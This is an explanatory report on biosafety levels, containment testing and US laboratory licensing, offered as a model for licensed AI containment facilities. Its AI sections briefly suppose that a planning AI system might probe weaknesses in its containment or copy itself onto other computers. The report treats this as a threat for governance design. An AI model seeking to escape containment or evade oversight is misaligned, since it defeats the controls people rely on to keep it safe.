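# Biosafety-level accreditation as a model for tiered AI containment facilities

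## Biosafety levels, accreditation and the proposal to copy them for AI

Biosafety levels are four graded sets of working practices, safety equipment and building features for laboratories that handle viruses, bacteria and other agents of disease. A school can teach microbiology at the lowest level, BSL-1, while research on Ebola virus belongs at the highest, BSL-4. BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories are called high-containment laboratories, and those at BSL-4 are also called maximum-containment laboratories. Governments, engineers and professional bodies have added tests, certificates, permits and inspections so that someone other than the laboratory's director can confirm that the containment works.

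Writers on AI governance have taken an interest in the biosafety system because of one kind of proposal. It would prohibit autonomous general AI (systems that can pursue goals across many kinds of task without step-by-step human direction) except in a few licensed, secure facilities, where researchers could continue to study it. Such a rule must specify how secure a facility has to be for a given experiment and who will check. The biosafety system already specifies both for work with biological hazards.

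### What a biosafety level describes

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Biosafety FAQ* defines biosafety levels as designations "applied to projects or activities". A level therefore applies to a piece of work and the place where it happens rather than to a germ, although people do talk of "a BSL-4 virus".

Biosafety levels are understandably confused with risk groups, a separate scale, also numbered one to four, that describes the germ. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) gives the risk group definitions that the main US health agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO) have accepted. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which prevention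 or treatment may exist. Risk Group 4 agents also cause serious or lethal disease, but usually no prevention or treatment is available. Both of the top groups pose a high danger to an infected person, but only Risk Group 4 also poses a high danger to the surrounding community.

A risk assessment connects an agent's risk group to a laboratory's biosafety level. The assessor must consider the agent, the planned work and the researchers' training before choosing a level. The procedure can greatly affect the risk. A culture in a sealed tube in a freezer threatens almost nobody, but the same culture in a faulty centrifuge can fill a room with particles small enough to inhale. In a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, WHO conceded that earlier editions had led readers to believe, mistakenly, that an agent's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level.

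US practice can lower or raise the biosafety level assigned to an agent. Laboratories may handle certain weakened vaccine strains at BSL-2 even though the parent viruses call for BSL-3 or BSL-4. A poorly understood pathogen that looks closely related to a dangerous one often starts at BSL-4 and stays there until researchers have enough data to move it down. However, staff may begin to work around needless safeguards, which makes the laboratory less safe than its level suggests.

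The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the standard US biosafety manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). The foreword to the 6th edition names "protocol-driven risk assessment" as the manual's core principle and says that no single document could list every combination of risk and safeguard. The four biosafety levels are therefore starting sets of safeguards that a laboratory can add to.

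GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison of national rules by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, has short descriptions of all four.

- **BSL-1** is for well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. Staff work at an open bench in lab coats, gloves and eye protection.
- **BSL-2** is for moderate-risk agents that may cause disease if a worker inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin. Any step that could splash or produce an aerosol moves into a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure with filters.
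- **BSL-3** is for agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. All the work happens in a cabinet, and staff may need respirators.
- **BSL-4** is for agents with a high risk of airborne spread that may cause life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or treatment exists. The laboratory is airtight, filters clean the air on its way out, and staff may have to wear full-body suits.

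Each level keeps the precautions of the one beneath it.

Biosafety specialists divide physical safeguards into primary and secondary barriers. Primary barriers stand between the agent and the worker, such as safety cabinets, sealed centrifuge cups and suits with their own air supply. Secondary barriers are features of the building, such as airlocks, ventilation that keeps air moving inward, exhaust filters and equipment that sterilises waste. If a technician drops a flask outside the cabinet, the cabinet can't contain the spill, and people down the corridor depend on the secondary barriers for protection. A BSL-1 laboratory has almost no secondary barriers beyond a door, while a BSL-4 facility must decontaminate everything that leaves, including air, water and staff.

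### How the levels came about

Laboratory workers were catching diseases from their cultures long before biosafety levels existed. Garbuglia and colleagues date the earliest case in the literature to 1893, when a researcher accidentally inoculated himself with the tetanus bacterium. In 1949 two American researchers, Sulkin and Pike, sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and counted 1,342 infections from 69 pathogens, with 39 deaths.

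The first systematic response came from weapons research. Arnold Wedum ran industrial health and safety at the US Army's biological warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland, from 1944 to 1969. *Global Safety and Health* (2025), a history of high-level laboratories, traces his thinking through a series of papers. In 1953 he described classes of safety cabinet, sealed sleeves for centrifuges and special housing for infected animals. By 1961 he was arguing that new equipment would not be enough without education, clear policies and strict enforcement. He also wanted laboratories to separate clean zones from contaminated ones. A 1964 paper attributed infections to aerosols from needles, pipettes, syringes and centrifuges, all ordinary laboratory equipment.

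Soon after, in 1965, R. C. Allen and colleagues proposed one scale for grading pathogens, from A (harmless) to H (extremely pathogenic), and another for laboratories, with three classes of containment. A biohazard committee had to approve the containment level for work with agents in classes E to G, and Allen's group also wanted regular inspections. Their proposal already had the main parts of the modern system, including grading agents separately from facilities.

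The US Public Health Service reduced the agent scale to four main classes in a 1969 booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*. The classification grew out of things that people could count or measure, but accounts differ on what Wedum contributed that year. Garbuglia and colleagues credit him with four levels of risk. *Global Safety and Health* credits him with four indicators for judging an agent: how many laboratory infections it had caused, how small a dose infected a human, whether it spread to unvaccinated control animals, and whether inoculated animals shed it in urine or faeces. The second account is more specific and probably better.

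In 1974 the US National Cancer Institute set three levels of containment for work with tumour viruses, to guard against a still hypothetical risk of human cancer. In 1975 the biochemist Paul Berg organised a conference at Asilomar, California, where scientists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, and the need for standard procedures. The next year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that set out four ascending levels of physical containment, with criteria for assigning each experiment to a level by its potential hazard. The guidelines also called for a biosafety committee at each institution to review the work. The episode is perhaps the most useful in this history for anyone thinking about AI, because a research community wrote down rules for graded containment before the harm had happened, with no record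 of recombinant DNA accidents to go on.

In 1978, the smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and caused a fatal infection. Britain set up its Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens the following year. According to *Global Safety and Health*, the US Army's infectious disease institute finished the first BSL-4 laboratory in the United States, also in 1978. WHO published the first edition of its biosafety manual, which included requirements for BSL-3 and BSL-4, in 1983, and the CDC and NIH published the first BMBL in 1984.

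### Five kinds of assurance

In ordinary speech, the phrase "an accredited BSL-4 laboratory" covers at least five separate activities that happen after construction. An imaginary US university that has built a BSL-4 laboratory to study Ebola virus can serve as an example.

Before any virus arrives, engineers verify that the containment systems perform as designed. They look for leaks in the walls, test the exhaust filters, and switch off a fan to see whether air still flows inward. They repeat the tests at set intervals because seals age and filters clog.

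**Certification** is a statement by an assessor that something meets a stated requirement. A technician tests one of the university's safety cabinets and signs a certificate for that cabinet. Somebody else may certify the whole suite, relying on the engineers' results. Garbuglia and colleagues list commissioning agents, biosafety professionals, independent inspection bodies, the institution's own biosafety committee and national authorities as possible certifiers. They also note that there is no single internationally harmonised scheme for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. The word "certified" therefore means little unless the reader knows who certified what, and against which requirement. For example, the university might hold a certificate under ISO 35001, the international standard for managing biological risk. That would be evidence about its training, records and incident reporting, but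 rather weak evidence about the building's structure, which existing standards do not fully cover.

**Accreditation** is formal recognition that an organisation is competent and impartial. An accreditation body might examine and accredit the firm that tests the university's filters. It might also accredit the university's laboratory to run diagnostic tests. Separate international standards cover testing laboratories, inspection bodies and the accreditation bodies themselves. The university could have an accurate, accredited Ebola test in a building that leaks, so accreditation does not replace certification of containment, as Garbuglia and colleagues stress.

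A **licence or registration** is permission from the state. Ebola virus is a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins that US law allows only registered entities to hold. The university must therefore register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run jointly, and the government can revoke the registration. This requirement gives the system legal force. The BMBL is authoritative but advisory. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, as GAO explains, bind institutions that receive NIH money for such research, whereas the select agent regulations carry legal penalties.

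During an **inspection**, officials from that programme visit the university. They can examine the equipment, paperwork and inventory of vials, and they can demand changes. A consultant might examine the same things and notice the same faults, but could only recommend changes.

A laboratory can pass one of these checks and fail another. The university's laboratory could pass every engineering test and still lose its registration because nobody can account for six missing vials. It could also satisfy its inspectors in March and have a torn seal by May. Countries also use the terms differently. In Australia, a government regulator certifies high-containment facilities, so certification there is much closer to official permission than a technician's approval of a cabinet is. Accreditation in the strict sense is a fairly small part of what keeps a maximum-containment laboratory following the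 rules, and someone who proposes "accreditation" for AI facilities may well mean licensing and inspection.

### Licensed facilities under a general prohibition

If a government prohibited autonomous general AI completely, the ban would also end most direct research on how such systems behave and how people might control them. The case for an exception is much the same as the case for letting a university keep Ebola virus, since nobody can test a treatment without the virus. Smallpox offers a close parallel to the "few licensed facilities" idea. Only two laboratories in the world work with the live virus, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one at Koltsovo in Russia.

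The danger of an AI experiment depends on the procedure as well as the system. In one experiment, researchers might study a stored copy of a system on a computer with no network connection, feeding it short inputs and recording what happens inside. In another, they might let a thousand copies of the same system write and run programs for a week, with tools and a way to exchange messages. The second experiment is clearly more dangerous, so a rule based only on the system would either restrict the first experiment too much or protect against the second too little. Biosafety specialists addressed this problem decades ago by considering the agent, the procedure and the facility separately. Applying their approach to AI would mean assessing the hazard of the system, then the hazard of the experiment, and using both to choose an AI containment tier, which is a graded set of requirements for the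 site. The distinction between primary and secondary barriers also carries over fairly well. Software limits around the running system would be the primary barrier, and the isolated network and guarded building would be the secondary one.

Other industries have licences and inspectors too, but biosafety seems to be the usual comparison mostly because pathogens can replicate. A chemical spill is limited to the amount in the tank, whereas an escaped virus can keep multiplying, as could an AI system able to copy itself onto other computers. In both cases, the effort has to go into preventing the first escape, because recall may be impossible. The AI industry is also familiar with the vocabulary, since the developer Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels.

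The comparison with biosafety is weakest when it comes to assigning risk groups. An agent's place in Risk Group 3 or 4 depends on what is known about the disease it causes, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. A newly trained AI system has no comparable record, and its developers may not know what it can do until they run it, which is the activity that needs containing. Biosafety practice starts poorly understood agents at a high level, and doing the same for AI would put most new systems of this kind in the top tier at first. That may be right, but it would be expensive and would need a procedure for moving systems down as evidence came in. An AI system capable of planning might also look for weaknesses in its containment, which a virus does not do, so engineering tests that treat the laboratory's contents as passive would miss part of the hazard.

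The four biosafety levels are the advisory part of the US system, so a regulator who copied only those would leave out its legally binding rules. A prohibition with exceptions looks more like the select agent rules, which bar anyone from holding listed agents without registration, give officials the right to enter facilities, and let the state withdraw permission.

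## What BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories must have, and how their containment is tested

US law requires a registered laboratory's biosafety and containment procedures to be "sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin", which is too general to inspect a building against. The Federal Select Agent Program therefore takes the details from the sixth edition of the BMBL (2020) and puts them into checklists, on which inspectors mark each item yes, no or not applicable. The manual is still advisory, but the checklists mean that laboratories are inspected against it.

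### BSL-3 laboratories

A BSL-3 laboratory, which does not have to be airtight, protects the rest of the building mainly through directional airflow. Fans draw more air out of the room than they push in, so air moves steadily from the corridor into the laboratory and out through an exhaust duct. Particles from a spill should therefore drift towards the exhaust rather than out under the door.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-3 Laboratories* requires several features beyond those of a BSL-2 laboratory. People enter through two self-closing doors, one after the other, so the laboratory does not open straight onto the corridor. Floors, walls, ceilings and seams are sealed. The ventilation runs through ducts, and the airflow must not reverse at the containment barrier when equipment fails. A gauge or other visible indicator shows workers which way the air is moving.

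The ventilation requirement depends on the work as well as the room. A CDC policy requires ducted ventilation in laboratories that handle an organism requiring BSL-3 containment, but it does not cover a team using a BSL-3 room for less hazardous work. When one group is working with a BSL-3 organism, any group working in the same room at the same time must also follow BSL-3 practices, even if its own organism is less dangerous.

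Staff handle infectious material in safety cabinets, which usually have an open front. Air flows in past the worker's arms, and a filter cleans it before it leaves. Florida State University's *BSL-3 Criteria* also allow other physical containment devices or suitable protective clothing. They call for specific training and for supervisors experienced with the agents.

That filter is normally a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter, which captures at least 99.97 per cent of particles 0.3 micrometres across, a size that is especially hard to trap. At BSL-3, the room's exhaust may have no such filter. Federal Select Agent Program inspectors check that any filters in the ventilation system ("if present") have yearly certificates. A BSL-3 laboratory can therefore depend on its cabinets to catch infectious particles and on its ducts to carry away whatever the cabinets miss. Some laboratories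 add exhaust filters or showers and call the result "BSL-3+", a category that no standard defines.

Laboratories sterilise most of their waste in an autoclave, which uses pressurised steam. Some also have equipment to treat liquid waste or to fumigate a whole room.

### Two kinds of BSL-4 laboratory

The BMBL describes two designs for BSL-4 laboratories. In a cabinet laboratory, workers handle the virus inside a sealed cabinet, while in a suit laboratory they wear sealed suits.

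In a cabinet laboratory, all work with infectious material happens inside a Class III safety cabinet, a gas-tight box with heavy gloves fixed into its wall. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Cabinet Laboratories* specifies that air enters through one HEPA filter and leaves through two in series. The gloves are the weak point, so staff inspect them before use, replace them every year and wear disposable gloves underneath in case one tears. The inside of the cabinet has no sharp edges that could cut them. Staff centrifuge cultures in sealed rotors inside the cabinet, and anything that comes out must pass through an autoclave, a tank of disinfectant or a fumigation chamber.

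Workers in a suit laboratory wear a one-piece suit fed with filtered air. The pressure inside the suit is higher than in the room, so if the fabric tears, air rushes out and keeps particles from drifting in. Because workers depend on an air hose, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* includes redundant compressors, failure alarms and enough emergency air for everyone inside to get out. Even in suits, staff open infectious samples only in a safety cabinet or similar device.

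To leave, the worker takes a chemical shower with the suit still on, removes the suit in an inner changing room, takes an ordinary shower and dresses in an outer changing room. The laboratory also needs a way to disinfect suits if the chemical shower breaks down, such as a gravity-fed tank of disinfectant.

All exhaust air from a suit laboratory must pass through two HEPA filters in series. If each filter lets through 0.03 per cent of particles and the two work independently, about one particle in 11 million gets past both. The second filter is probably more important as a backup than for this extra filtration, because a tear in one filter or a gap in its frame can let through far more than 0.03 per cent.

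### The sealed room and its exits

Both designs have the same kind of shell. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Core Laboratories* requires walls, floors and ceilings that form a sealed inner surface, including around every pipe and cable that passes through it. The stated purposes are to allow fumigation and to keep out animals and insects. While the laboratory is running, fans are the main means of keeping particles in, as at BSL-3. The shell matters more when the fans stop or when staff fill the room with disinfectant gas.

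A BSL-4 laboratory has its own ventilation system, and none of its air recirculates. It can share a system only with laboratories that have the same ventilation requirements, and only if filters and gas-tight dampers can isolate each one. A spare exhaust fan is compulsory, while a spare supply fan is only recommended, because losing the exhaust is much more dangerous. If the supply fan stops, the room draws air in more strongly. If the exhaust stops while the supply keeps running, pressure builds in the room and pushes contaminated air out through any gap. To prevent this, an interlock, a control that stops one machine from running unless another is in a safe state, must link the two sets of fans.

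The agent can also escape in wastewater. Drains, sinks and chemical showers empty into a treatment system that has to kill the agent by a proven method, preferably heat, before the liquid reaches the public sewer. The laboratory tests the process with real microorganisms at least once a year, because a tank's gauge can show the right temperature while part of the tank is too cold. Water from body showers and toilets can go straight to the sewer. Pipes that supply the laboratory have two devices in series to stop liquid from flowing back.

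Solid objects leave through a double-door autoclave, whose outer door opens only after a full cycle. Steam would destroy a live sample, so staff put it in a sealed, leak-proof container, put that inside an unbreakable one, and pass the package through disinfectant. Nobody may open the inner container outside BSL-4 unless a validated method, such as gamma radiation, has killed the contents. The laboratory must keep its own data showing that the method works. CDC and NIH added an appendix on inactivation to the sixth edition because the need for such evidence had become more prominent.

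Emergency power must start automatically for the exhaust, breathing air, alarms, lighting, doors and safety cabinets. The monitoring and control systems should have an uninterruptible supply as well, because they would otherwise stop working until the generator started. Before anyone begins work each day, staff inspect the containment and life-support systems and record the results.

### Why WHO gave up the four levels

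WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, also from 2020, replaced the four numbered levels with three groups of measures. The manual says the aim was to balance safety measures against the actual risk of the work, case by case. *Core requirements* apply to every laboratory. *Heightened control measures* and *maximum containment measures* are added when a risk assessment finds a need for them, according to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, a guide from ABSA, an association of biosafety professionals.

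The chapter order of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* reflects this change, with risk assessment placed before any list of safeguards. The manual treats risk as the probability that a hazard will cause harm combined with the severity of that harm. The assessor gathers information, evaluates the risks, plans how to control them, chooses the measures and later reviews whether they worked. Core requirements come next and cover ordinary matters such as good technique, training, the receipt of specimens, waste and emergency response.

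WHO had two main reasons. One was the old confusion between risk groups and biosafety levels, and the other was money. WHO argued that choosing measures flexibly makes better use of limited resources than tying each pathogen to a fixed level. A hospital laboratory in a poor country may have to diagnose a Risk Group 3 disease every day. If everyone assumes this requires a full BSL-3 suite, the hospital may stop testing or build a suite it cannot maintain. Spending the money on a good safety cabinet and regular training might have prevented more infections.

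The new approach does make laboratories harder to compare. A visitor who knows a laboratory's BSL number knows roughly what to expect in the building, and an inspector can compare two BSL-3 laboratories item by item. Under WHO's scheme, two competent assessors could choose different measures for the same experiment, and an inspector would have to judge their reasoning as well as the equipment. The manuals differ less in practice than this suggests, because the BMBL's levels are also only starting points.

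### One virus at several levels

The same virus can pose different risks depending on the procedure. During the pandemic, people tested themselves at home for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. US laboratories generally ran routine diagnostic tests for it at BSL-2, and they grew it at BSL-3.

The user of a home test mixes a small swab sample with liquid and drips it onto a strip. A laboratory polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test uses a similar swab to check for the virus's genetic material. Many methods break the virus apart with chemicals early on. The machine then makes a very large number of copies of short stretches of genetic code, which cannot infect anybody. The main danger is at the start, when a technician opens a tube that may contain live virus.

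In virus isolation, by contrast, the researcher puts live virus into a dish of cells so that it will multiply, and may end up with far more infectious virus than the swab contained. The researcher then often pipettes, shakes or spins the liquid, any of which can put droplets into the air. A small spill at this stage could expose everyone in the room, so directional airflow is worth the expense.

WHO used the same example to support its new manual. It pointed out that rapid tests, PCR and virus isolation took place under very different containment, from settings outside any laboratory to heightened control measures. It listed the procedure and the titre (the concentration of infectious virus in a sample) as factors to weigh alongside the pathogen's properties. The example is also consistent with the BMBL, since using BSL-2 for diagnosis and BSL-3 for culture is a fairly ordinary application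 of the old levels. It mainly shows why neither manual should be used as a table for looking up viruses.

### Verification at BSL-4

Laboratories have to verify the equipment described so far, because all of it could be installed and still fail to contain a virus. The Federal Select Agent Program has had a verification policy for BSL-3 since August 2011, but for more than a decade it had no equivalent for BSL-4. The program's *Policy Statement for BSL-4 and ABSL-4 Laboratory Verification* (2023), a set of slides for laboratories, explains that officials wanted to state their expectations for testing, maintenance and records. ("ABSL" is the equivalent level for work with infected animals.) The program published a draft for comment in January 2022 and the final policy in February 2023.

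The Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4)/Animal BSL-4 (ABSL-4) Laboratory Facility Verification Requirements* (2023) calls for tests before the laboratory opens, every year afterwards, and after any major change or the repair of any major problem. A footnote defines "annual" as every 365 days. Without that definition, a laboratory could test in January of one year and December of the next, almost two years apart, and claim to have tested annually.

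"Major change" includes replacing a fan or damper and changing the programmed logic of the building automation system, the computer that runs the ventilation. Treating logic changes as major would suit AI containment facilities well, because their barriers would consist largely of software that is updated every few weeks. Recurring breakdowns, faulty alarms and failed interlocks all count as major problems.

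The imaginary university could test its new Ebola laboratory before any virus arrives, when a failure would hurt nobody. Engineers first recalibrate the pressure gauges and sensors, since every later result depends on them. They confirm that air flows inward under normal conditions, and then start causing failures on purpose.

They begin with the exhaust fan. Suppose the laboratory has a volume of 300 cubic metres, the ventilation changes the air ten times an hour, and the pressure is normally 50 pascals below that of the corridor. (Atmospheric pressure is about 101,000 pascals.) If the exhaust stopped instantly and the supply kept running into a perfectly sealed room, the pressure would rise by about 280 pascals every second, eliminating the 50-pascal margin in about a fifth of a second. Real fans take time to spin down, which slows the rise, but an airtight room still leaves little time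 to respond. The spare fan has to take over and the interlock has to hold back the supply before the pressure in the laboratory rises above the pressure outside.

The engineers also stop the supply fan. Here the danger is to the building, since a strong exhaust can lower the pressure in a tightly sealed room enough to damage it. Tradeline (2014), a trade publication on laboratory construction, describes a BSL-3 project at the University of South Alabama that had to be "structurally stable when subjected to maximum negative pressure". The university hired an outside firm to verify the containment when the building was 95 per cent complete, so any weak wall found then would have been found late in construction.

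Next the engineers cut the normal power. Everything may stop for a moment before the generator starts, and fans and dampers then restart at different speeds. Once the system settles, the engineers restore normal power, which forces a second switch that should also be tested. One of the firm's consultants told Tradeline that inward airflow is easy to maintain in normal operation but tends to reverse while systems shut down and restart in sequence, because each component takes time to react.

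To pass, the laboratory must show that no air escaped past the containment boundary in any of these tests. Air may move briefly from one contaminated room to another, but it must not reach a space such as a public corridor. The Federal Select Agent Program accepts graphs of room pressure from the building automation system as evidence for the switch to backup power. This is convenient, but it means that the system that controls the fans also produces the evidence that they worked. Calibrating the sensors beforehand partly addresses this problem.

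Technicians also test the filters every year, and the Federal Select Agent Program requires filter housings that let them scan each filter for leaks separately. In a typical scan, a technician releases a harmless mist on the dirty side of the filter and moves a probe slowly across the clean side to find any spot where too much comes through. Testing each filter separately is important when there are two in series, because a sound second filter could hide a hole in the first.

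Other staff confirm that autoclaves, chemical showers and effluent tanks still run at the temperatures, pressures and volumes that killed test organisms when the laboratory first validated the equipment. They repeat the biological test at least once a year. They also check the quality of the main and backup breathing air, certify the safety cabinets and replace defective seals. Every alarm must work, including those for fire, airflow, life support and security.

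The policy puts interlocks and leaks in the shell on a separate list of routine work, which the laboratory must perform and document on a continuing basis. It sets no fixed interval for these. If a door interlock fails two days after a yearly test, the laboratory should therefore discover the failure before the next yearly test, but how soon depends on its own schedule.

The laboratory runs these tests itself or hires someone to run them, and federal inspectors mostly see the records. The policy is precise about which failures to simulate but much less precise about who should observe the tests.

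### Measuring a leak

Failure tests mainly check the fans and controls. A pressure-decay test checks only the room's shell, with the fans off. Engineers close the doors and dampers, change the pressure in the room, shut off the pump and measure how quickly leaks return the pressure to that of the surroundings.

A commonly quoted criterion for the pressure decay test starts with a pressure difference of 500 pascals and allows a loss of no more than 250 pascals over 20 minutes. National standards and a building's own specification may set other figures. The Federal Select Agent Program mentions the test as a way to find cracks and check door seals and dampers, but its policy does not require the test or set a pass mark.

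For the same 300-cubic-metre room, a loss of 250 pascals means that about 0.25 per cent of the air has leaked:

250 ÷ 101,000 × 300 m³ ≈ 0.74 m³

That is 740 litres in 20 minutes, or 37 litres a minute. The room's ventilation moves about 50,000 litres a minute in ordinary use, so a laboratory that only just passes is leaking less than a thousandth of its normal airflow. Through very fine cracks, the leak is roughly proportional to the pressure difference, and the pressure *p* after *t* minutes follows a simple curve:

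*p*(*t*) = 500 × *e*^(−*kt*)

A laboratory that loses exactly half the test pressure in 20 minutes has *k* ≈ 0.035 per minute. At the start of the test, with a difference of 500 pascals across the walls, it leaks about 50 litres a minute. At a working difference of 50 pascals, it would leak about 5 litres a minute, and this would be clean air coming in, because the laboratory is at the lower pressure.

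A pressure difference of 500 pascals exerts a force on a wall 10 metres long and 3 metres high equal to the weight of about one and a half tonnes. Temperature changes can distort the test result. A change of one degree Celsius in the air of a sealed room shifts the pressure by nearly 350 pascals, which is more than the permitted loss, so slight warming or cooling during the test could make a tight room fail or a cracked one pass. Engineers therefore have to keep the temperature steady or correct for it.

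Neither kind of test can replace the other. A room may hold its pressure perfectly but have a faulty interlock that would put it under positive pressure in an emergency. In a room with excellent fans, a cracked wall may go unnoticed for years because air keeps flowing inward through the crack until the fans stop.

### How BSL-3 ventilation tests differ

The testing rules for BSL-3 laboratories are less strict. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *BSL-3/ABSL-3 Verification* (2014), someone with expertise in the ventilation system simulates fan and power failures before the laboratory opens. The laboratory has to repeat these tests only if the system undergoes a major change or develops a major problem, so it could operate for ten years on its original results if neither happens.

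The standard for passing is also lower for BSL-3 laboratories. A BSL-4 laboratory must switch to a spare exhaust fan if its main one fails, but a BSL-3 laboratory without a spare may let its airflow drop to zero, as long as air does not flow out. If the pressure rises briefly, the BSL-3 laboratory may still pass. The engineer can repeat the test and hold a smoke stick at the bottom of the closed door to see which way the smoke moves. The anteroom between the two doors counts as part of the containment area, so the laboratory still passes if smoke drifts into the anteroom but no further.

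Every year, staff confirm by observation that air flows inward, that the wall gauge agrees with what they see, and that alarms and decontamination equipment work. They also look for cracks and maintain the exhaust motors. The sixth edition of the BMBL seems to expect more. The Federal Select Agent Program (2023) quotes the manual's statement that BSL-3 facilities undergo tests "annually or after significant modification", which a reader could reasonably take to include the failure tests, but the programme's own policy does not require those tests every year.

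A separate US standard, ANSI/ASSP Z9.14, provides methods for inspecting and testing the ventilation of BSL-3 laboratories and their animal equivalents. It does not cover BSL-4. The standard first appeared in 2014, and the American National Standards Institute lists the 2020 edition as the most recent (ANSI, 2020). According to the summary by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, it covers fan failures, backup power, leakage, interlocks, airlocks, filters and alarms.

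Z9.14 is voluntary unless another rule makes it binding. NIH (2020) explains that laboratories may use it in whole or in part, and recommends applying it after a renovation or a change of agents, procedures or key personnel. Personnel changes are plausibly included because a new manager may inherit a ventilation system that only the previous manager understood.

The University of California's *High-Containment Facility Operations, Maintenance, & Validation Standard* (2025) requires the university's high-containment laboratories, none of which is above BSL-3, to pass yearly tests based on Z9.14. Each laboratory's records must include results for supply-fan failure, exhaust-fan failure and a real or simulated power cut. Unlike the federal policy, the university's standard requires the failure tests to be repeated and covers laboratories that hold no select agents. A local committee decides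 by risk assessment which parts of Z9.14 apply, and it can approve exceptions, but lack of money cannot be the main reason for one. Each campus must plan long-term funding for tests and repairs, including for periods when research grants run short. If an institution declines to pay, the laboratory may have to close.

### What happens when people come back

Yearly tests usually take place in an empty laboratory. At the University of California, staff secure the infectious materials, sterilise the waste and decontaminate the rooms as needed before engineers and contractors come in. This is sensible, because switching off an exhaust fan while someone is handling live virus would be dangerous. But it means the tests don't show how well the laboratory contains pathogens while people are working in it.

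An open-fronted safety cabinet relies on a gentle flow of incoming air, which people might disrupt just by walking past or opening a door. *The Impact of Air Inflow and Interfering Factors* describes an experiment on this problem in a room used to train staff for Ebola diagnostic laboratories in West Africa. The researchers tested cabinets with a door opening nearby, a fan blowing across the front, people walking past and a person working at the cabinet. They also slowed the incoming air to imitate poor maintenance. They used a potassium iodide test, which releases fine particles inside the cabinet and measures how many escape. Tests of this type come about as close to normal working conditions as an engineering test can, and UK guidance recommends them for open-fronted cabinets in BSL-3 laboratories.

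The containment tests measure air, but much of what the checklists require concerns how staff behave. Staff must inspect their gloves before use, avoid recapping needles by hand and report near misses. They must enter the laboratory only when they have a reason to, and shower on the way out. An inspector can read the procedure for each of these and watch people follow it during a visit. Registered laboratories must also hold a drill or exercise at least once a year, record any problems and revise their plans. A drill can reveal that nobody knows where the emergency disinfectant is, but it is less likely to reveal what a tired researcher does unobserved at the end of a long shift.

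BSL-4 laboratories, for example, have strict rules on double packaging, disinfectant and proven inactivation for samples, and they can validate their inactivation methods thoroughly. But a researcher can still pick up the wrong tube and take out live virus instead of the killed sample. The tube goes through the disinfectant in its sealed containers as usual, the fans keep running, the pressure stays at its set point and no alarm sounds. The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody opens the tube in an ordinary laboratory.

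## Who licenses, accredits and inspects these laboratories

A researcher who accidentally carries live virus out of a BSL-4 laboratory may have to tell the government, depending on the country, the virus and, in the United States, sometimes who paid for the work. US law mostly regulates the possession of particular organisms. China also requires approval of the building and the experiment, while Canada licenses nearly everyone who works with dangerous human pathogens.

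### The United States

The United States does not require a federal licence just to open a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory. The strictest rules apply when a laboratory seeks a select agent and, with some exemptions, must register. For a human pathogen, the health secretary issues a certificate valid for up to three years, under *Registration and related security risk assessments* in the US federal regulations.

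The people who handle the agents need clearance too. According to Texas A&M University's *Biosafety and Biosecurity: Policy Landscape and Recommendations* (Heye, Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2024), the FBI checks everyone with access, including the technicians who look after infected animals. People who work with the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, also undergo continuing suitability assessments.

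According to GAO, the institution must also inspect every registered room each year and audit its stored vials whenever a collection moves or a lead researcher arrives or leaves. Federal inspectors may arrive without notice. The institution must immediately report any theft, loss, release or occupational exposure, so if the researcher's virus was a select agent, the university must tell the government.

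The government can suspend or revoke a registration if the holder no longer meets the rules, or if it judges this necessary to protect public health and safety. The holder must then stop using the agents at once, secure them and follow instructions for disposing of them. A revocation stays in force until any appeal is decided, according to FindLaw's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration* (2025). Government laboratories can lose permission too. In 2019, the US Army's infectious disease institute temporarily lost permission to work with select agents at BSL-4 after its ageing infrastructure, especially its wastewater plant, began to fail, according to Heye and colleagues.

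The rules are much weaker for agents outside the select agent list. The BMBL is only advice, and the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA are a condition of NIH funding. An institution that takes any NIH money for such research must follow them even in projects that someone else pays for, but a company without NIH money does not have to.

Federal policies on dual-use research, which someone could misuse to cause harm, also depend on federal funding. The White House issued a new policy in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. GAO found that the health department was still following policies from 2012 and 2014.

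Suppose a private company grows ordinary tuberculosis bacteria with its investors' money. The BMBL would put this work at BSL-3, but no federal body has to approve the laboratory before it opens or check its airflow afterwards, because the bacterium is not a select agent, the company hasn't modified it, and no NIH grant is involved. The company could also work with the MERS coronavirus without registering. Heye and colleagues criticise leaving the virus off the select agent list, since MERS has a fatality rate of about 35 per cent.

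The company would still have some legal duties. Heye and colleagues count only two binding sets of US regulations on biosafety and biosecurity, the select agent rules and export controls. That seems too few, because Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024), in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, also list rules on shipping, imported pathogens, laboratory animals and workers' exposure to blood. Some local governments have their own controls on high-containment laboratories. But none of the federal rules they list amounts to a general licence to run such a laboratory.

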